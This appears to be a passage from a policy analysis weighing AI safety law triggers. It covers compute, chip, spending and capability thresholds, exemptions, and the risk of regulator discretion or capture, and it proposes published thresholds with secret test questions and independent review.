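A single compute threshold has advantages. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says that training compute correlates strongly with the abilities of a given type of model, is fairly easy to define and measure, and automatically exempts smaller developers. Agreement on one number also helps companies comply. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to match the three state laws, which Mondaq describes as a de facto national standard. A company that exceeds a published threshold has little room to argue in court, whereas several triggers give it several definitions to dispute. Even the spending trigger in the worked case depends on an accounting choice.

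An "or" rule also covers more companies that pose no risk. A spending threshold could cover an online shop that trains large recommendation systems, and a chip threshold could cover a weather service. Ball and Ramakrishnan reduce the problem by counting only spending on general-purpose AI, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing. Exemptions need their own definitions, and companies will lobby for more exemptions. New York's legislature exempted only data centers for public research, while Governor Hochul's order has a longer list of exemptions.

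The burden can stay small if developers that meet a trigger at first only have to register and run standard tests. A weather service could do that once and have nothing further to do. Heavier duties, such as audits and security rules, would apply only to developers whose models did badly on the tests.

Flexible rules give regulators more discretion, which they may misuse. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for review, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this a "dangerous precedent" in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. He fears the government could use this discretion against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic, which had a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Ansari adds that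 large AI companies could capture a regulator and use it to suppress academic and open-source research.

Published criteria, time limits and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but they would also help developers plan around the rules. Secret tests are harder to game but easier to abuse. A workable compromise is to publish the thresholds for who must be tested, keep the test questions secret, and let a court or an independent panel review the results.

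Thresholds for training compute and for chips owned or rented probably provide most of the benefit. The first covers the largest new models, and the second covers developers that rely on inference or spread their chips across many sites. A spending threshold adds less because developers with large budgets usually have many chips too. Megawatt thresholds are useful to grid planners but add little to a safety law. If regulators could add only one more trigger, it should be the capability test, since neither of the first two thresholds covers a small developer with a dangerous model.
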